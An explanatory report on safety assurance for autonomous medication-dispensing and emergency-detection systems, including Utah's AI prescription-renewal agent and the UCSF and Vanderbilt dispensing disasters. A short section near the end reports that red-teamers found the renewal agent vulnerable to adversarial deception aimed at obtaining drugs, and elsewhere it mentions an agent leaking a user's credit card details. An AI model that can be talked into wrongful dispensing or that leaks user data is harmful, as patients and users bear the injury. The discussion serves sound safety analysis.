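# Safety assurance for autonomous medication dispensing and emergency response agents in healthcare

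## Which medical machines act on their own, and what assuring their safety means

Some medical machines and programs supply medicines, adjust doses, detect emergencies or call for help without a clinician approving each case. Hospitals have used the older kinds, such as dispensing cabinets and defibrillators, for decades. Programs built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots, are newer. In January 2026 Utah became the first US state to approve one for decisions about renewing prescriptions, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026). Safety assurance means showing, with evidence that others can challenge, that such a system is safe enough for a particular use.

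Two examples show the range of medical machines that act on their own. A Utah resident running low on amlodipine, which she takes for high blood pressure, opens a web application from the company Doctronic. She proves her identity, photographs the bottle and answers questions about side effects, other medicines and recent illness. If the program finds the renewal appropriate, it sends her pharmacy an authorisation for another 30, 60 or 90 days' supply. In the second example, a man collapses in a railway station, and a bystander sticks the pads of an automated external defibrillator to his chest. The device reads his heart rhythm and determines whether a shock could help. If so, a fully automatic model delivers the shock by itself.

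The prescription renewal can usually wait a day, and a pharmacist sees it before the patient gets any tablets. At the station, a delay may kill the man, the bystander can't check the defibrillator's reading, and nobody can undo a shock.

### Prescribing, renewing, dispensing and administering

The Utah Department of Commerce's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) lets Doctronic's AI program "authorize the renewal" of a verified prescription to a licensed pharmacist, but rules out new prescriptions and changes to existing treatment. These terms are narrower than Utah's announcement, which described Doctronic as the first AI "to legally prescribe routine refills".

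The difference matters because several separate steps lie between a doctor's decision and the patient receiving a drug. Under the Utah Code's *Pharmacy Practice Act*, prescribing means issuing a prescription, an order from a licensed practitioner. Authorising a renewal extends such an order for a further period, with the same drug at the same dose. The Act's definition of dispensing covers interpreting and evaluating the order as well as supplying the drug in a labelled container. Administering means applying the drug directly to the patient's body, for example by injection. The Utah Code's *Dispensing Practice*, a separate part of the law for prescribers who supply drugs themselves, also excludes prescribing and administering from the meaning of "dispense".

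A renewal agent is an AI system that authorises further supply of a medicine a clinician has already prescribed. A pharmacist still has to dispense the medicine. Under the Utah agreement, the pharmacist sees a label identifying the renewal as AI-generated and can refer it to a Doctronic physician. The pharmacist's review can catch an unreasonable dose, a duplicate drug or a harmful interaction, but it is less likely to catch a mistaken answer the patient gave the agent, because the pharmacist was not part of that conversation.

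Dispensing cabinets (locked, computer-controlled drug stores on hospital wards) and pharmacy robots (machines that pick and pack medicines) operate later in the medication process. Utah law classes such equipment as "automated pharmacy systems", a category that excludes mixing and administering drugs. In hospitals, a nurse usually administers them. Scan4Safety's *Closed Loop Medicines* (2026), a map of medicine handling from an NHS programme in England, places a final check at that point, when staff confirm the "five rights": the right patient, drug, dose, route and time.

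After a clinician prescribes insulin, an insulin controller performs two of these acts, setting the doses and delivering them through a pump. A pharmacist or the patient can catch a wrong prescription renewal before it causes harm, but a wrong insulin dose is delivered before either of them can check it.

### Detecting, alerting and responding

Emergency systems can be divided in a similar way, by whether they detect, alert or respond. Detecting means recognising from measurements or a patient's words that an emergency may be under way. Alerting means telling someone who can help, and responding means doing something about the emergency itself. A hospital's sepsis alarm detects signs of a life-threatening reaction to infection and alerts doctors and nurses, who give the antibiotics. A defibrillator both detects an emergency and responds to it.

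A correct detection doesn't help the patient if the nurse who gets the message is busy with someone else or has stopped trusting the alarm. Testing the detector alone therefore covers only part of an alarm's safety, and the rest depends on staffing and how people respond. Renewal agents also have a small emergency role. Doctronic's proposal to Utah, which forms part of the agreement, includes monitoring software that looks for dangerous situations during a renewal and sends urgent cases to a physician.

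### A scale of authority to act

Authority to act is what a system may do to or for a patient without a person's approval of that particular case. It has four steps:

- **Suggests.** The system gives a score, a warning or a recommendation, and a person carries out whatever follows.
- **Acts after approval.** The system prepares the action and carries it out once a person has agreed.
- **Acts unless vetoed.** The system announces the action and goes ahead if nobody stops it in time.
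- **Acts with later review.** The system goes ahead at once, and people check some or all of its decisions afterwards.

The last two steps follow a classification from the American Medical Association (AMA), which maintains the codes US doctors use for billing. The AMA's *CPT Appendix S*, revised in May 2026, defines three levels of autonomous software. At Level I, a clinician must implement or reject each recommendation. Level II software must allow a reasonable opportunity to stop an action before it happens. Level III software starts treatment by itself and continues unless a clinician intervenes. The clinician reviews its performance, typically over many interventions. The classification is based on a program's output and the role of that output in care, regardless of the underlying technology. The AMA's *CPT Editorial Panel strengthens AI taxonomy to keep pace with tech* reports that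 43 billing codes now carry one of the classification's labels, in fields that include insulin dosing. Appendix S doesn't assign named devices to levels, so the placements in this table are based on how each machine works.

| System | What it does | Step on the scale | Who could still catch an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis alarm | Warns staff about a patient | Suggests | The doctor or nurse who reads the warning |
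| Dispensing cabinet | Releases a medicine to a nurse | Acts after approval, except in an override | The nurse at the bedside |
| Pharmacy robot | Picks and packs against a prescription | Acts after approval | Pharmacy staff, then the nurse or patient |
| Semi-automatic defibrillator | Decides whether to advise a shock | Acts after approval | The rescuer, who presses the button |
| Fall-detecting watch | Calls for help after a countdown | Acts unless vetoed | The wearer, who can cancel |
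| Fully automatic defibrillator | Decides on a shock and delivers it | Acts with later review | Nobody, in practice |
| Insulin controller | Sets and delivers doses repeatedly | Acts with later review | The wearer, after the dose |
| Renewal agent in Utah | Authorises further supply | Acts after approval at first, with later review planned | The pharmacist, then the patient |

Some of these placements are less clear-cut than they look in the table. A rescuer using a semi-automatic defibrillator approves the shock but usually cannot read a heart rhythm, so the approval mostly confirms that nobody is touching the patient. A nurse who overrides a cabinet takes a medicine without the usual check, which removes the approval that justified the cabinet's place on the scale.

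Utah's renewal agent is the hardest to classify because its authority changes over time while its software may stay the same. Physicians are meant to check every renewal before it is issued for the first 250 patients, then move to checking renewals after they are issued. In April 2026 a physician was still reviewing every refill, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026). Even after that first stage, a pharmacist can stop a renewal, but how well this works as a safeguard depends on whether a busy pharmacist has a reason to look closely.

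A system can move along the scale like this because people grant it authority. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, treat autonomy as a design decision separate from capability, and describe it by the user's role, which ranges from operator through approver to observer. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) applies the idea to organisations, with five levels of allowed autonomy. From the third level up, agents act, and their failures "become actions rather than advice".

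### How much autonomy is in use

Medical AI agents do very little on their own, at least according to people who work with them. For *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now*, Aránguiz Dias, Jafari and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 developers, clinicians and researchers in the United States between August and December 2025. Nearly all of them said that current systems need continuing human oversight. One clinical AI researcher called these systems "0% autonomous" because a physician is always involved. Another participant described an assistant for programming deep brain stimulators, which are implants that treat some movement disorders. It cut the clinician's time from fifteen minutes to five per patient, but the clinician still reviewed the settings before they took effect.

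Twenty interviews are a small sample, many of the participants were researchers or students, and all of them spoke before Utah's programme began. Still, a physician was checking all of Utah's AI renewals months later, and *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026), a survey from July, also found no medical agent that fully carries out a whole clinical workflow with minimal oversight. These findings concern agents that reason about patients in general terms. Insulin controllers and automatic defibrillators have more authority than any of those agents, but each has it over only one narrow task.

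### Hazards, errors and the meaning of assurance

Safety engineers use a few ordinary words in strict senses. Harm is injury to the patient, including injury from not receiving needed care. A hazard is a state of the system or its surroundings that can lead to harm. An error mode is a distinct way the system can go wrong, such as giving a wrong dose or missing an emergency.

Suppose the woman with high blood pressure had her amlodipine dose halved last month but photographs the old bottle. The outdated label is a hazard, authorising the old dose is the error mode, and the harm occurs if she takes the tablets and faints. As a safeguard, Doctronic's protocol has the program query Surescripts, a network that carries US prescription records, and pass the case to a physician if a newer prescription shows a different dose. The hazard existed before the program did anything, which is a good reason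 to look for hazards before choosing the tests.

Verification is checking that the builders made the system as specified. The Utah agreement restricts the program to a list of 192 medicines, so a tester can request medicines that are not on the list and confirm that none goes through. Validation is checking that the system is fit for its real use, and a program that meets its specification could still be wrong for a particular patient. The list includes the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban and the heart-rhythm drug flecainide. A patient taking one of these may forget a nosebleed or misremember a blood test, so validation has to examine whether an automated interview can establish that the patient should stay on the drug, and therefore whether the drug belongs on the list.

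Assurance is justified confidence that a system is safe enough, with the justification set out so that an outsider can inspect and dispute it. It draws on verification and validation, and on facts about where the system is used, such as whether a physician is on duty to take the cases it hands over.

### Why accuracy is not enough

An accuracy figure measures how often an agent makes errors, not how serious they are. Two renewal agents could each be right in 990 cases out of 1,000, but one might make its ten mistakes on vitamin D and the other on apixaban, in patients who have started to bleed. Aránguiz Dias and colleagues cite a real benchmark from outside medicine that gave the same score of zero to an agent that declined to answer and to one that leaked a user's credit card details.

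Measuring accuracy can also miss harmful omissions, because everything in an answer can be correct while the patient goes without a needed test. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) used 100 real cases in which a generalist doctor had written to a specialist for advice. Specialists rated the possible actions in each case by benefit and harm. In results that extend to models from 2026, following a model's recommendations could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the model. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. Doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases, so even the worst model was safer than inaction. No patient received the models' advice, so the figures measure potential harm in written consultations and cannot give an injury rate for renewals.

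A good score may also come from a different task than the one the machine will perform. Doctronic supported its application with a study of 500 urgent-care video or phone visits, in which its AI's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases and its treatment plan matched in 99.2%. Renewing a long-standing prescription is a different task. Agreement with a clinician is also weaker evidence than showing that the answer was right, because both could be wrong.

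High accuracy brings its own risk. Wu and colleagues point to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other available information shows it is wrong. A reviewer who has seen 200 correct renewals in a row may not read the next one closely.

### Rules, predictors and language-model agents

The AMA's classification can ignore what is inside a system, but testers cannot, because different constructions fail in different ways.

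Fixed rules are conditions that a person wrote down, such as opening a drawer only if there is an order, or sounding an alarm if the pulse passes a set limit. The same input always gives the same output. Rules fail when the people who wrote them did not foresee a situation, or when the input data is wrong. Testers can check each branch and try values just above and below each limit.

A trained predictor learns its behaviour from the records of past patients. In many sepsis alarms, such a model turns measurements into a risk score, and the hospital or the manufacturer chooses the score at which the alarm sounds. Lowering this threshold raises sensitivity, the share of real emergencies that the detector flags, but reduces specificity, the share of non-emergencies it correctly leaves unflagged. Some errors are therefore certain, and testing consists of counting them. The count has to come from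 patients like those the system will be used on, because a predictor can get worse without any visible fault when it moves to a hospital with different patients or record-keeping habits.

A language-model agent is a large language model with access to tools, such as a records search or a link to a pharmacy, that works towards a goal through a series of steps. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* that, unlike a model that answers a single question, an agent takes steps that have effects outside the conversation, and a small early error can grow into a serious action. If the agent misreads the drug name on a bottle, every sensible question that follows is about the wrong drug. Every model that Wu and colleagues tested did worse when they varied details of their cases without changing the right course of action. One professor of medicine told Aránguiz Dias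 and colleagues that a multi-agent system, asked repeatedly which clinical trials the same patient could join, sometimes listed four and sometimes none.

Testing only an agent's final answer is therefore not enough. Qi and colleagues recommend also measuring the process, including how often the agent breaks a constraint and whether its records of each step are complete. An agent that approves the right renewal without asking about allergies passes a test of outputs but will eventually harm someone.

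Real products mix the three constructions. Doctronic's design has a fixed list of permitted drugs, image recognition for the label and a conversational model for the interview. Each part needs its own kind of test, and the connections between them need testing too. Aránguiz Dias and colleagues report research on multi-agent medical systems in which agents that rarely invented information when working alone did so at rates approaching 14% once they were linked, because errors from earlier agents led later ones to do the same.

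## How automated dispensing goes wrong

Dispensing machines can harm patients even when they work exactly as their hospitals configured them. In San Francisco, a robot packed the 38½ tablets ordered for a boy who needed one. In Nashville, a cabinet dispensed a paralysing drug to a nurse who was looking for a sedative.

Jia, Lawton and colleagues (2021) note in *A Framework for Assurance of Medication Safety using Machine Learning* that studies of the whole medication process typically find errors in a high proportion of hospital prescriptions, but that staff correct most of them before giving the drug. Automation can therefore do harm by introducing new errors or by removing a step at which staff used to notice existing ones.

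Nobody has a good figure for how often this happens. In *New Insights on Safety and Health IT*, an interview on the US government's patient-safety website, AHRQ PSNet, the University of California, San Francisco physician Robert Wachter cited a study of about 100,000 reported medication errors. It attributed 6% to technology, but he thought the true share was higher. If a doctor misses an important warning because there were 57 others that day, the error may be reported as the doctor's. Wachter also said he would not go to a hospital that lacked electronic records, computerised ordering or barcoding, because those tools catch errors as well as cause them.

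### The error modes

The "five rights" that staff confirm at the bedside cover many medication errors, but not a drawer stocked with the wrong vials or a medicine that never arrives.

| Error mode | Common cause | Who could catch it | Likely harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong drug | Similar names on a search list, or similar vials | The nurse, by reading the label or scanning it | Anything from none to death within minutes |
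| Wrong dose or unit | Pounds entered as kilograms, or a total dose entered as a dose per kilogram | The pharmacist, then the nurse | Overdose, or treatment too weak to work |
| Wrong patient | A nurse opens another patient's record at the cabinet | The nurse, by scanning the wristband | One patient gets an unneeded drug and another may miss a dose |
| Wrong time | An ordering screen fills in an unsuitable start time or frequency | The pharmacist or the nurse | The drug builds up, or treatment starts late |
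| Wrong stocking | Staff load the wrong drug or strength into a drawer | A second person at loading, then the nurse | The same error for every patient supplied from that drawer |
| Omission | Nobody enters the order, or it lapses | Anyone who notices that nothing came, often the patient | The illness goes untreated |
| Duplicate supply | Two prescribers order one drug, perhaps under different names | The pharmacist or the patient | A double dose |
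| Missed interaction | An incomplete list of medicines, or a dismissed warning | The pharmacist | Bleeding or other toxic effects, or a drug that stops working |

Most of these are errors of commission, in which the patient receives the wrong thing, rather than omission, in which the patient doesn't receive something they need. Machines that check medicines can catch errors of commission more easily because the check usually starts when somebody opens a drawer or scans a packet. An omission can go unchecked if nobody does either.

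Unit errors can start before anyone orders a drug. In AHRQ PSNet's *Weighty Mistake*, an emergency department recorded a 17-month-old girl's weight as 25 kg when she weighed 25 lb, or 11.3 kg. The doctors based her antibiotic dose on that weight and prescribed 225 mg three times a day. She had her first dose and went home. Her mother, a medical student, noticed the weight on the discharge papers the next evening, and the hospital cut the dose to 113 mg. A weight of 25 kg is normal for a child of about eight, so software that compared weight with age could have flagged the error when staff entered it.

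Most reported errors in patient weight do not harm the patient. The Pennsylvania Patient Safety Authority analysed 1,291 reports of incorrect weights filed between December 2008 and November 2015. The error reached the patient in 966 of them, and 396 needed monitoring or treatment to rule out or prevent harm. Eleven patients were harmed, eight of them in events involving high-alert drugs, where a mistake is most likely to cause serious injury. The analysis covers only reported errors, so it can't be used to estimate a rate for hospitals in general. It does suggest that a machine handling high-alert drugs needs much stronger evidence of safety than its overall error rate.

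Timing errors often come from default settings. One hospital's ordering system offered phenytoin, an epilepsy drug, three times a day unless the doctor changed the entry. After an error, the hospital reset the default to once a day, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Finding Fault With the Default Alert*. Starting a drug late can also amount to omitting it. AHRQ PSNet describes an elderly patient with acute cholangitis, a dangerous infection of the bile ducts, whose antibiotic was not due until 24 hours after admission. The commentary attributes the delay to poor communication within the team and the way staff used the ordering system. The right drug had been ordered, so checking only for an order would have missed the delay.

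Stocking errors happen before any patient is involved. Patient Safety Solutions' *Patient Safety Tip of the Week* describes a cabinet on a neonatal unit that staff had filled with heparin, a drug that prevents clotting, at 10,000 units per millilitre. Nurses were used to taking vials of 10 units per millilitre from that cabinet and did not notice that these vials were a thousand times as concentrated. Opening the correct drawer does not prevent this kind of error. A 2008 survey by the Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), a US body that collects reports of medication errors, found gaps in double-checking both when staff filled cabinets and when they took drugs out.

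Hospitals rely heavily on computer warnings to catch duplicate medications and drug interactions, but doctors override up to 95% of these warnings. In a study that AHRQ PSNet summarises, clinicians at one institution overrode nearly 340,000 warnings in three years. Nearly all the overrides of duplicate-drug and allergy warnings were appropriate, but most overrides of warnings about a patient's kidneys or age were not. The institution used an older system built in-house, so the numbers may not apply elsewhere, but the pattern makes sense because clinicians who dismiss hundreds of pointless warnings get used to dismissing them.

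A hospital can make a warning very hard to dismiss. AHRQ PSNet's *Unintended effects of a computerized physician order entry nearly hard-stop alert* (2016) describes a randomised trial of a warning that essentially prevented doctors from prescribing warfarin, a blood thinner, together with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic that can strengthen warfarin's effect. As the title indicates, the warning also had unintended effects. If a patient on warfarin has an infection that needs this antibiotic, such a block can delay necessary treatment. Designers who use a block to prevent errors of commission therefore have to check whether it causes errors of omission.

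### The San Francisco overdose

Wachter's 2015 book *The Digital Doctor* centers on an overdose at his own hospital, UCSF. Pablo Garcia, a 16-year-old with a rare disease that caused repeated infections, was in its children's hospital for a colonoscopy. He regularly took Septra, a brand of trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, and should have taken one 160 mg tablet.

*Wachter's Digital Doctor explores the dark side of health IT* (Salber, 2015) describes an error that began when a pharmacist asked a resident, a doctor in training, to change her original order so that the dose would be 160 mg. She typed 160, meaning the total dose. The hospital had configured its ordering system to keep whichever unit the doctor had used last, which was milligrams per kilogram of body weight, so the new order was for 160 mg per kilogram.

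From there the computer's arithmetic was right. Working back from the 38½ tablets, the boy weighed about 38.5 kg:

160 mg/kg × 38.5 kg = 6,160 mg

6,160 mg ÷ 160 mg per tablet = 38.5 tablets

The ordering system had warnings for such cases, but it could not separate serious errors from trivial ones, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Why we still need human relationships in an era of digital medicine* (2015), which reports a talk by Wachter. Clinicians often overrode the warnings because there were so many. The resident was used to warnings for orders such as Tylenol, a common painkiller, every four hours for a feverish child, according to O'Reilly's *The Doctor*, an extract from the book. The warning about a 38-fold overdose was one more interruption, and the resident confirmed the order.

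The order then went to a pharmacist. Another extract, O'Reilly's *The Pharmacist*, explains that UCSF did not allow any order to pass directly from the doctor to the nurse, and that a pharmacist had to sign off every order for a child. The pharmacist could have caught the error, since a pharmacist knows what a normal dose of Septra looks like, but approved the order. Wachter thinks the staff saw what they expected to see, which is easy to believe because somebody had just corrected the order to "160".

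A robot, whose task was to supply what was on the order, then prepared the 38½ tablets. A pharmacist counting out that many for a single dose would have had time to wonder why.

The last check was at the bedside, as the Boston public broadcaster GBH describes in *When Technology and Patient Care Collide* (2016). The nurse had worked at the hospital for ten months and was covering a ward she didn't know that day. The dose seemed large to her, and she thought about asking the head nurse, who was busy. She scanned the barcode on the first tablet, and the computer confirmed a dose of 39 tablets. She wondered whether the boy was in a research programme. His mother had told him that he would probably have to take a lot of pills before the procedure, so he had no particular reason to object and swallowed them all. Hours later he had a seizure and stopped breathing, but he eventually recovered.

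Salber concludes that the staff relied on the computer more than on their common sense. That seems a little unfair to the nurse, who did have doubts and used the tool the hospital had given her to resolve them. But a barcode scan only compares the packet in the nurse's hand with the order. It would have caught a different drug or a packet meant for another patient, but not an error in the order itself. To someone already in doubt, a successful scan looked like independent confirmation that the order was right.

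On paper, the hospital had several safeguards between the doctor and the boy, but the robot and the scan both used the doctor's order as the standard for a correct dose. Only the warnings, the pharmacist and the nurse's unease drew on other information, such as the usual size of a dose. An assessor who counted the robot and the scan as two further independent barriers against a wrong dose would have badly overestimated the system's safety.

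Two changes would have addressed the error closer to its source. The ordering screen could have made the doctor choose a unit each time. The hospital could also have set an absolute maximum for a single dose of Septra, far above what a doctor would normally want, and refused any order over it. A limit that high would rarely interfere with treatment, unlike the block on warfarin with an antibiotic, but it would not have stopped smaller overdoses.

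### The vecuronium death at Vanderbilt

Charlene Murphey, 75, died at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in 2017 after a nurse gave her the wrong drug from a dispensing cabinet, although the medication order was correct.

Murphey was in neurological intensive care with bleeding in the brain when doctors sent her for a scan. She was claustrophobic and asked for something to calm her. ISMP's *Safety Enhancements Every Hospital Must Consider*, published in January 2019, uses a federal report to reconstruct what happened next. Her doctor ordered a small dose of Versed, a brand name for the sedative midazolam, and a pharmacist verified the order within minutes. Murphey's own nurse was covering for a colleague, so she sent another nurse, who was helping across the unit and training a newcomer.

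At the cabinet, the nurse opened the patient's profile, which lists the drugs a pharmacist has verified for that patient. She typed "VE" for Versed and found nothing, because the cabinet was searching by generic name. She could have typed the generic name, "midazolam", or changed the search setting, but she switched to override and typed "VE" again. The first result was vecuronium, which paralyses the muscles, including those used for breathing. Doctors give it to patients whose breathing they have taken over, for example with a ventilator. A red box on the screen warned that the drug should be for an urgent order, but the cabinet still opened.

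Several clues could still have revealed the error. Vecuronium is a powder that must be dissolved, while Versed is sold as a liquid. The nurse noticed the powder and turned the vial round to read the mixing instructions, but did not read the name on the front. She also missed, or misunderstood, the words "WARNING: PARALYZING AGENT" on the seal. She went down to radiology, checked the patient's identity and gave the injection.

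Then she left for her next task. The hospital's policy did not specify how staff should monitor a patient after such a drug. A technician occasionally checked the patient by camera and assumed from her closed eyes that she was resting. The picture was too poor to show whether her chest was moving. After 25 to 30 minutes, another member of staff found her without a pulse. A team restarted her heart, but lack of oxygen had damaged her brain, and she died after doctors withdrew life support.

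This error is almost the reverse of the one in San Francisco, where the machines carried out a wrong order. At Vanderbilt the order was correct, but the override disconnected the cabinet from it. A barcode scan before the injection would probably have stopped the nurse, because vecuronium did not match anything on the patient's list. Radiology had no barcode equipment, according to ECRI's *Criminalization of Human Error and a Guilty Verdict*. In San Francisco the bedside scan gave false reassurance, so a hospital has to ask which errors a check can detect before relying on it.

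People still disagree about how much of the blame belongs to the nurse, RaDonda Vaught. A jury found her guilty of two felonies. *Limit Use of ADC Overrides to Keep Patients Safe*, from the operating-room nurses' association AORN, reports that she lost her licence and received three years' probation. *Avoiding the Blame Game in Preventing Medical Errors*, from the US patient-safety organisation ECRI, cites her account to the inspectors that she neither checked the drug's name nor stayed with the patient. ECRI objects that the prosecution ignored failures throughout the hospital's medication process, including the two-letter search, the storage of vecuronium outside a sealed box, and orders that used a brand name discontinued in 2003. It also argues that prosecuting errors makes staff hide them.

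Both accounts can be true, but ECRI's is more useful for judging a cabinet. If the hospital removed one careless nurse, the cabinet would still offer vecuronium to the next person who typed "VE".

Jia and colleagues borrow a distinction from safety research between *work-as-imagined*, the process as its planners describe it, and *work-as-done*, what staff actually do. Planners imagine an override as a way to get a drug in an emergency, when waiting for a pharmacist could be fatal. At Vanderbilt, the override served as a way around a failed search for a drug that a pharmacist had already approved. A safety assessment that assumed overrides happened only in emergencies would have missed this use. Jia and colleagues propose using hospital records to find such gaps between planned and actual use after a system goes into service, and revising the safety argument accordingly.

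### What the guidance asks of cabinets

Automated dispensing cabinets are the main way most hospitals distribute drugs, according to ISMP's *Guidelines for the Safe Use of Automated Dispensing Cabinets*, which are meant to set standard practices for hospitals and manufacturers. The American Society of Health-System Pharmacists updated its own guidelines in August 2021. Sweeney notes in *Guidelines aim to improve automated dispensing cabinet safety* that these cover changes of supplier and upgrades as well as first installations.

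ISMP's 2019 advice after the Vanderbilt death is the most specific on overrides. It asks hospitals to:

- allow overrides only in defined urgent situations, when waiting for a pharmacist's review would significantly endanger the patient
- keep the list of drugs available by override short, and require a reason for each use even if the drug is on the list
- have a second practitioner check the patient, drug, strength, route and purpose when someone removes certain drugs by override
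- remove paralysing drugs from places that don't routinely need them, and elsewhere keep them in sealed kits or, inside cabinets, in pockets with locked lids
- scan barcodes before giving a drug, in every part of the hospital
- review overrides every day, and look each month for patterns by drug, user and location.

ISMP also wants the screen to interrupt anyone who tries to take out a paralysing drug. The user would have to enter a purpose and confirm that the patient is, or will be, on a ventilator or having their breathing supported by hand. ISMP concedes that the cabinet may not be able to refuse the drug even if the answer is wrong, which makes the measure weaker than it sounds. Vaught had already gone past a warning on the screen and another on the vial, and ISMP says that the vial warnings have not worked consistently. Moving the drug out of the cabinet avoids this reliance on staff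 reading warnings.

ISMP asked manufacturers to let users search by brand and generic name at the same time, and to require at least five letters before showing any results. Two major makers, BD and Omnicell, agreed to consider changing their searches. BD preferred to require as many letters as it takes to isolate one drug, which would be three for Versed and vecuronium.

Stricter access can delay urgent treatment, such as when a doctor needs a paralysing drug at once to put a breathing tube into a patient. ISMP accepts overrides for that purpose, so a hospital can't simply aim for zero. The monthly figures are more useful for finding causes. If nurses on one ward keep overriding for a drug that pharmacists have already approved, the cause may be the search screen or the drug's name, which retraining the nurses will not fix. AORN reports that similar errors continue.

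### Where a renewal agent can make the same errors

A renewal agent can make many of these errors, although it can't take the wrong vial from a drawer. If it matches a request to the wrong record, the wrong patient gets the drug. If it authorises 90 days of tablets when another pharmacy has just sent the same drug under a brand name, the patient may take both. If the patient forgets to mention an antibiotic from a walk-in clinic, the agent may miss an interaction. The San Francisco case is especially relevant to renewals because the agent starts from an existing prescription. Confirming that the prescription is genuine doesn't show that it is still right for the patient.

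In a letter calling for the suspension of Utah's programme with Doctronic, the state's Medical Licensing Board said that each renewal needs a fresh look at the dose, side effects, reasons not to take the drug and new interactions (Cabrera, 2026, *Medical Licensing Board calls for suspension of Utah pilot program*). Without that, the board wrote, patients "may remain on outdated or suboptimal therapy for months or years". Such a renewal could satisfy all five rights, with the patient getting the right tablets at the prescribed dose, even though nobody had ordered a blood test or change of treatment that the patient needed.

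Most of the severe errors that Wu and colleagues found in language models' advice were omissions, which is some reason to take the board's point seriously. A program that asks a fixed set of questions about one drug may omit less than a model giving open-ended advice, but its list may not include a question that a particular patient needs to be asked.

Refusing a renewal can be harmful too. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy defends the programme partly by saying that it helps patients get refills without gaps. A patient who runs out of blood-pressure tablets while waiting for an appointment has suffered an error of omission. Suppose that 1,000 patients ask for renewals, and that careful physicians would approve 950 and want to see the other 50. An agent that approved everything would agree with the physicians 95% of the time and make 50 errors of commission. An agent that referred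 everyone would make no such errors, but it would delay treatment for up to 950 people who didn't need to wait.

A study of an autonomous dispensing agent should report wrongful approvals and wrongful refusals separately. It should compare the agent with the care its patients would otherwise get, which for some is a prompt call from their own doctor and for others is two weeks without medicine.

Language models could also serve as a second check on orders, looking for wrong doses and drug interactions. Unlike the robot or the barcode scan, a model with data on a child's usual dose would have had a basis for flagging the Septra order. But clinicians would see the flag as a warning, and they already override most of the warnings they see. The model's value would depend as much on keeping false alarms rare as on finding errors.

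### Deliberate misuse

The failures described so far are honest mistakes, but some people will try to deceive a medication agent, for instance to get drugs for someone else or to sell. A conversational system is more exposed to this than a locked cabinet because it has to act on what they write.

Cabrera reports that outside testers hired to attack the Utah system (red teaming) found "potential vulnerabilities under adversarial usage", though the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents. In a statement responding to the medical board's criticism, Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle said the company was taking part in the process as designed, with safeguards and physicians involved. The statement did not address the testers' findings.

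The usual error rates are a poor measure of the risk that someone will deliberately deceive a dispensing agent. When a patient confuses the agent by accident, the next patient probably won't use the same words, but someone who finds a way to deceive it can repeat the method and share it. An error rate of one in 10,000 might be tolerable for accidents and still give poor protection against a person who can keep trying until an attempt works.

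The more dependable defences lie outside the conversation. Utah's programme excludes controlled and addictive drugs, which removes many of the most likely targets. If separate software enforces the list of permitted drugs, a person who talks the model into a bad decision still can't get a drug that isn't on the list. As long as a physician approves each renewal, anyone who deceives the agent also has to deceive the physician.

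## How emergency detection goes wrong

An emergency detector can miss a patient who needs help, or raise a false alarm and draw a nurse away from someone else. It can also raise a correct alarm too late. If a doctor has already recognised the emergency and begun treatment, the alarm doesn't help the patient, but many tests still count it as a success.

Many of an emergency detector's errors come from its alarm threshold, and whoever sets the threshold decides whether missed emergencies or false alarms will be more common. By contrast, investigators can often trace a dispensing error to something that went wrong that day, such as a dose entered in the wrong unit.

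### Late alarms that count as correct

Suppose a woman arrives at hospital with a fever. At 10 am a doctor suspects sepsis, orders a blood culture to look for bacteria and starts antibiotics. The alarm program picks up the antibiotic order from her record, raises her risk score and alerts the ward at 10.30. At 1 pm, blood results show that her kidneys are failing, so she now meets the formal definition of sepsis. A tester who compares the alarm with that definition will record a correct prediction made two and a half hours early, even though the alarm was no use to the doctor, who had started treatment half an hour before it.

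The first sepsis model from Epic Systems, which supplies electronic records software to many US hospitals, was open to this problem because it used antibiotics as a predictor. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that the model identified high-risk patients in 87% of cases. That fell to 63% when the model had only data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and to 53% when it had only data from before anyone ordered a blood culture.

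These percentages are probably AUROC scores, not the share of sepsis cases the model caught. AUROC is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than a randomly chosen patient without it, so guessing scores 50%. If they are AUROC scores, the model did little better than guessing until doctors had begun to act.

Testers can allow for this by choosing an earlier deadline. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) repeated their analysis with the deadline set at the doctors' first relevant order. That order could be for antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test (a blood test doctors use when they suspect sepsis). In the woman's case, the deadline would move from 1 pm to 10 am, so the alarm at 10.30 would no longer count as a prediction.

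### Why most alarms can be false

Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of a detector's alarms that are real emergencies. It depends on how common the emergency is as well as on the detector:

PPV = real alarms ÷ (real alarms + false alarms)

Both kinds of alarm are shares of all the patients checked:

real alarms = sensitivity × share of patients with the emergency

false alarms = (1 − specificity) × share of patients without it

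Take a sepsis alarm with a sensitivity of 33% and a specificity of 83%, in a hospital where 7% of patients develop sepsis:

real alarms = 0.33 × 0.07 = 0.0231

false alarms = 0.17 × 0.93 = 0.1581

PPV = 0.0231 ÷ (0.0231 + 0.1581) = 0.127, or about 13%

Of 10,000 patients, 700 have sepsis. The alarm sounds for 231 of them and misses the other 469. It also sounds for 1,581 patients who don't have sepsis. It classifies about 80% of patients correctly, but a program that never raised an alarm would classify about 93% correctly.

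A much better detector can have a far lower PPV if the emergency is rare. Suppose a device has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99.9%, and looks for something that happens once in every 100,000 checks:

real alarms = 0.9 × 0.00001 = 0.000009

false alarms = 0.001 × 0.99999 = 0.00099999

PPV = 0.000009 ÷ 0.00100899 = 0.0089, or about 0.9%

Fewer than one alarm in 100 is real, and even a sensitivity of 100% would raise that share only to about 1%. Cutting false alarms to one in 100,000 checks would raise it to 47%. Developers of a detector for rare emergencies therefore have to focus on specificity, and they need a very large number of uneventful checks to measure it.

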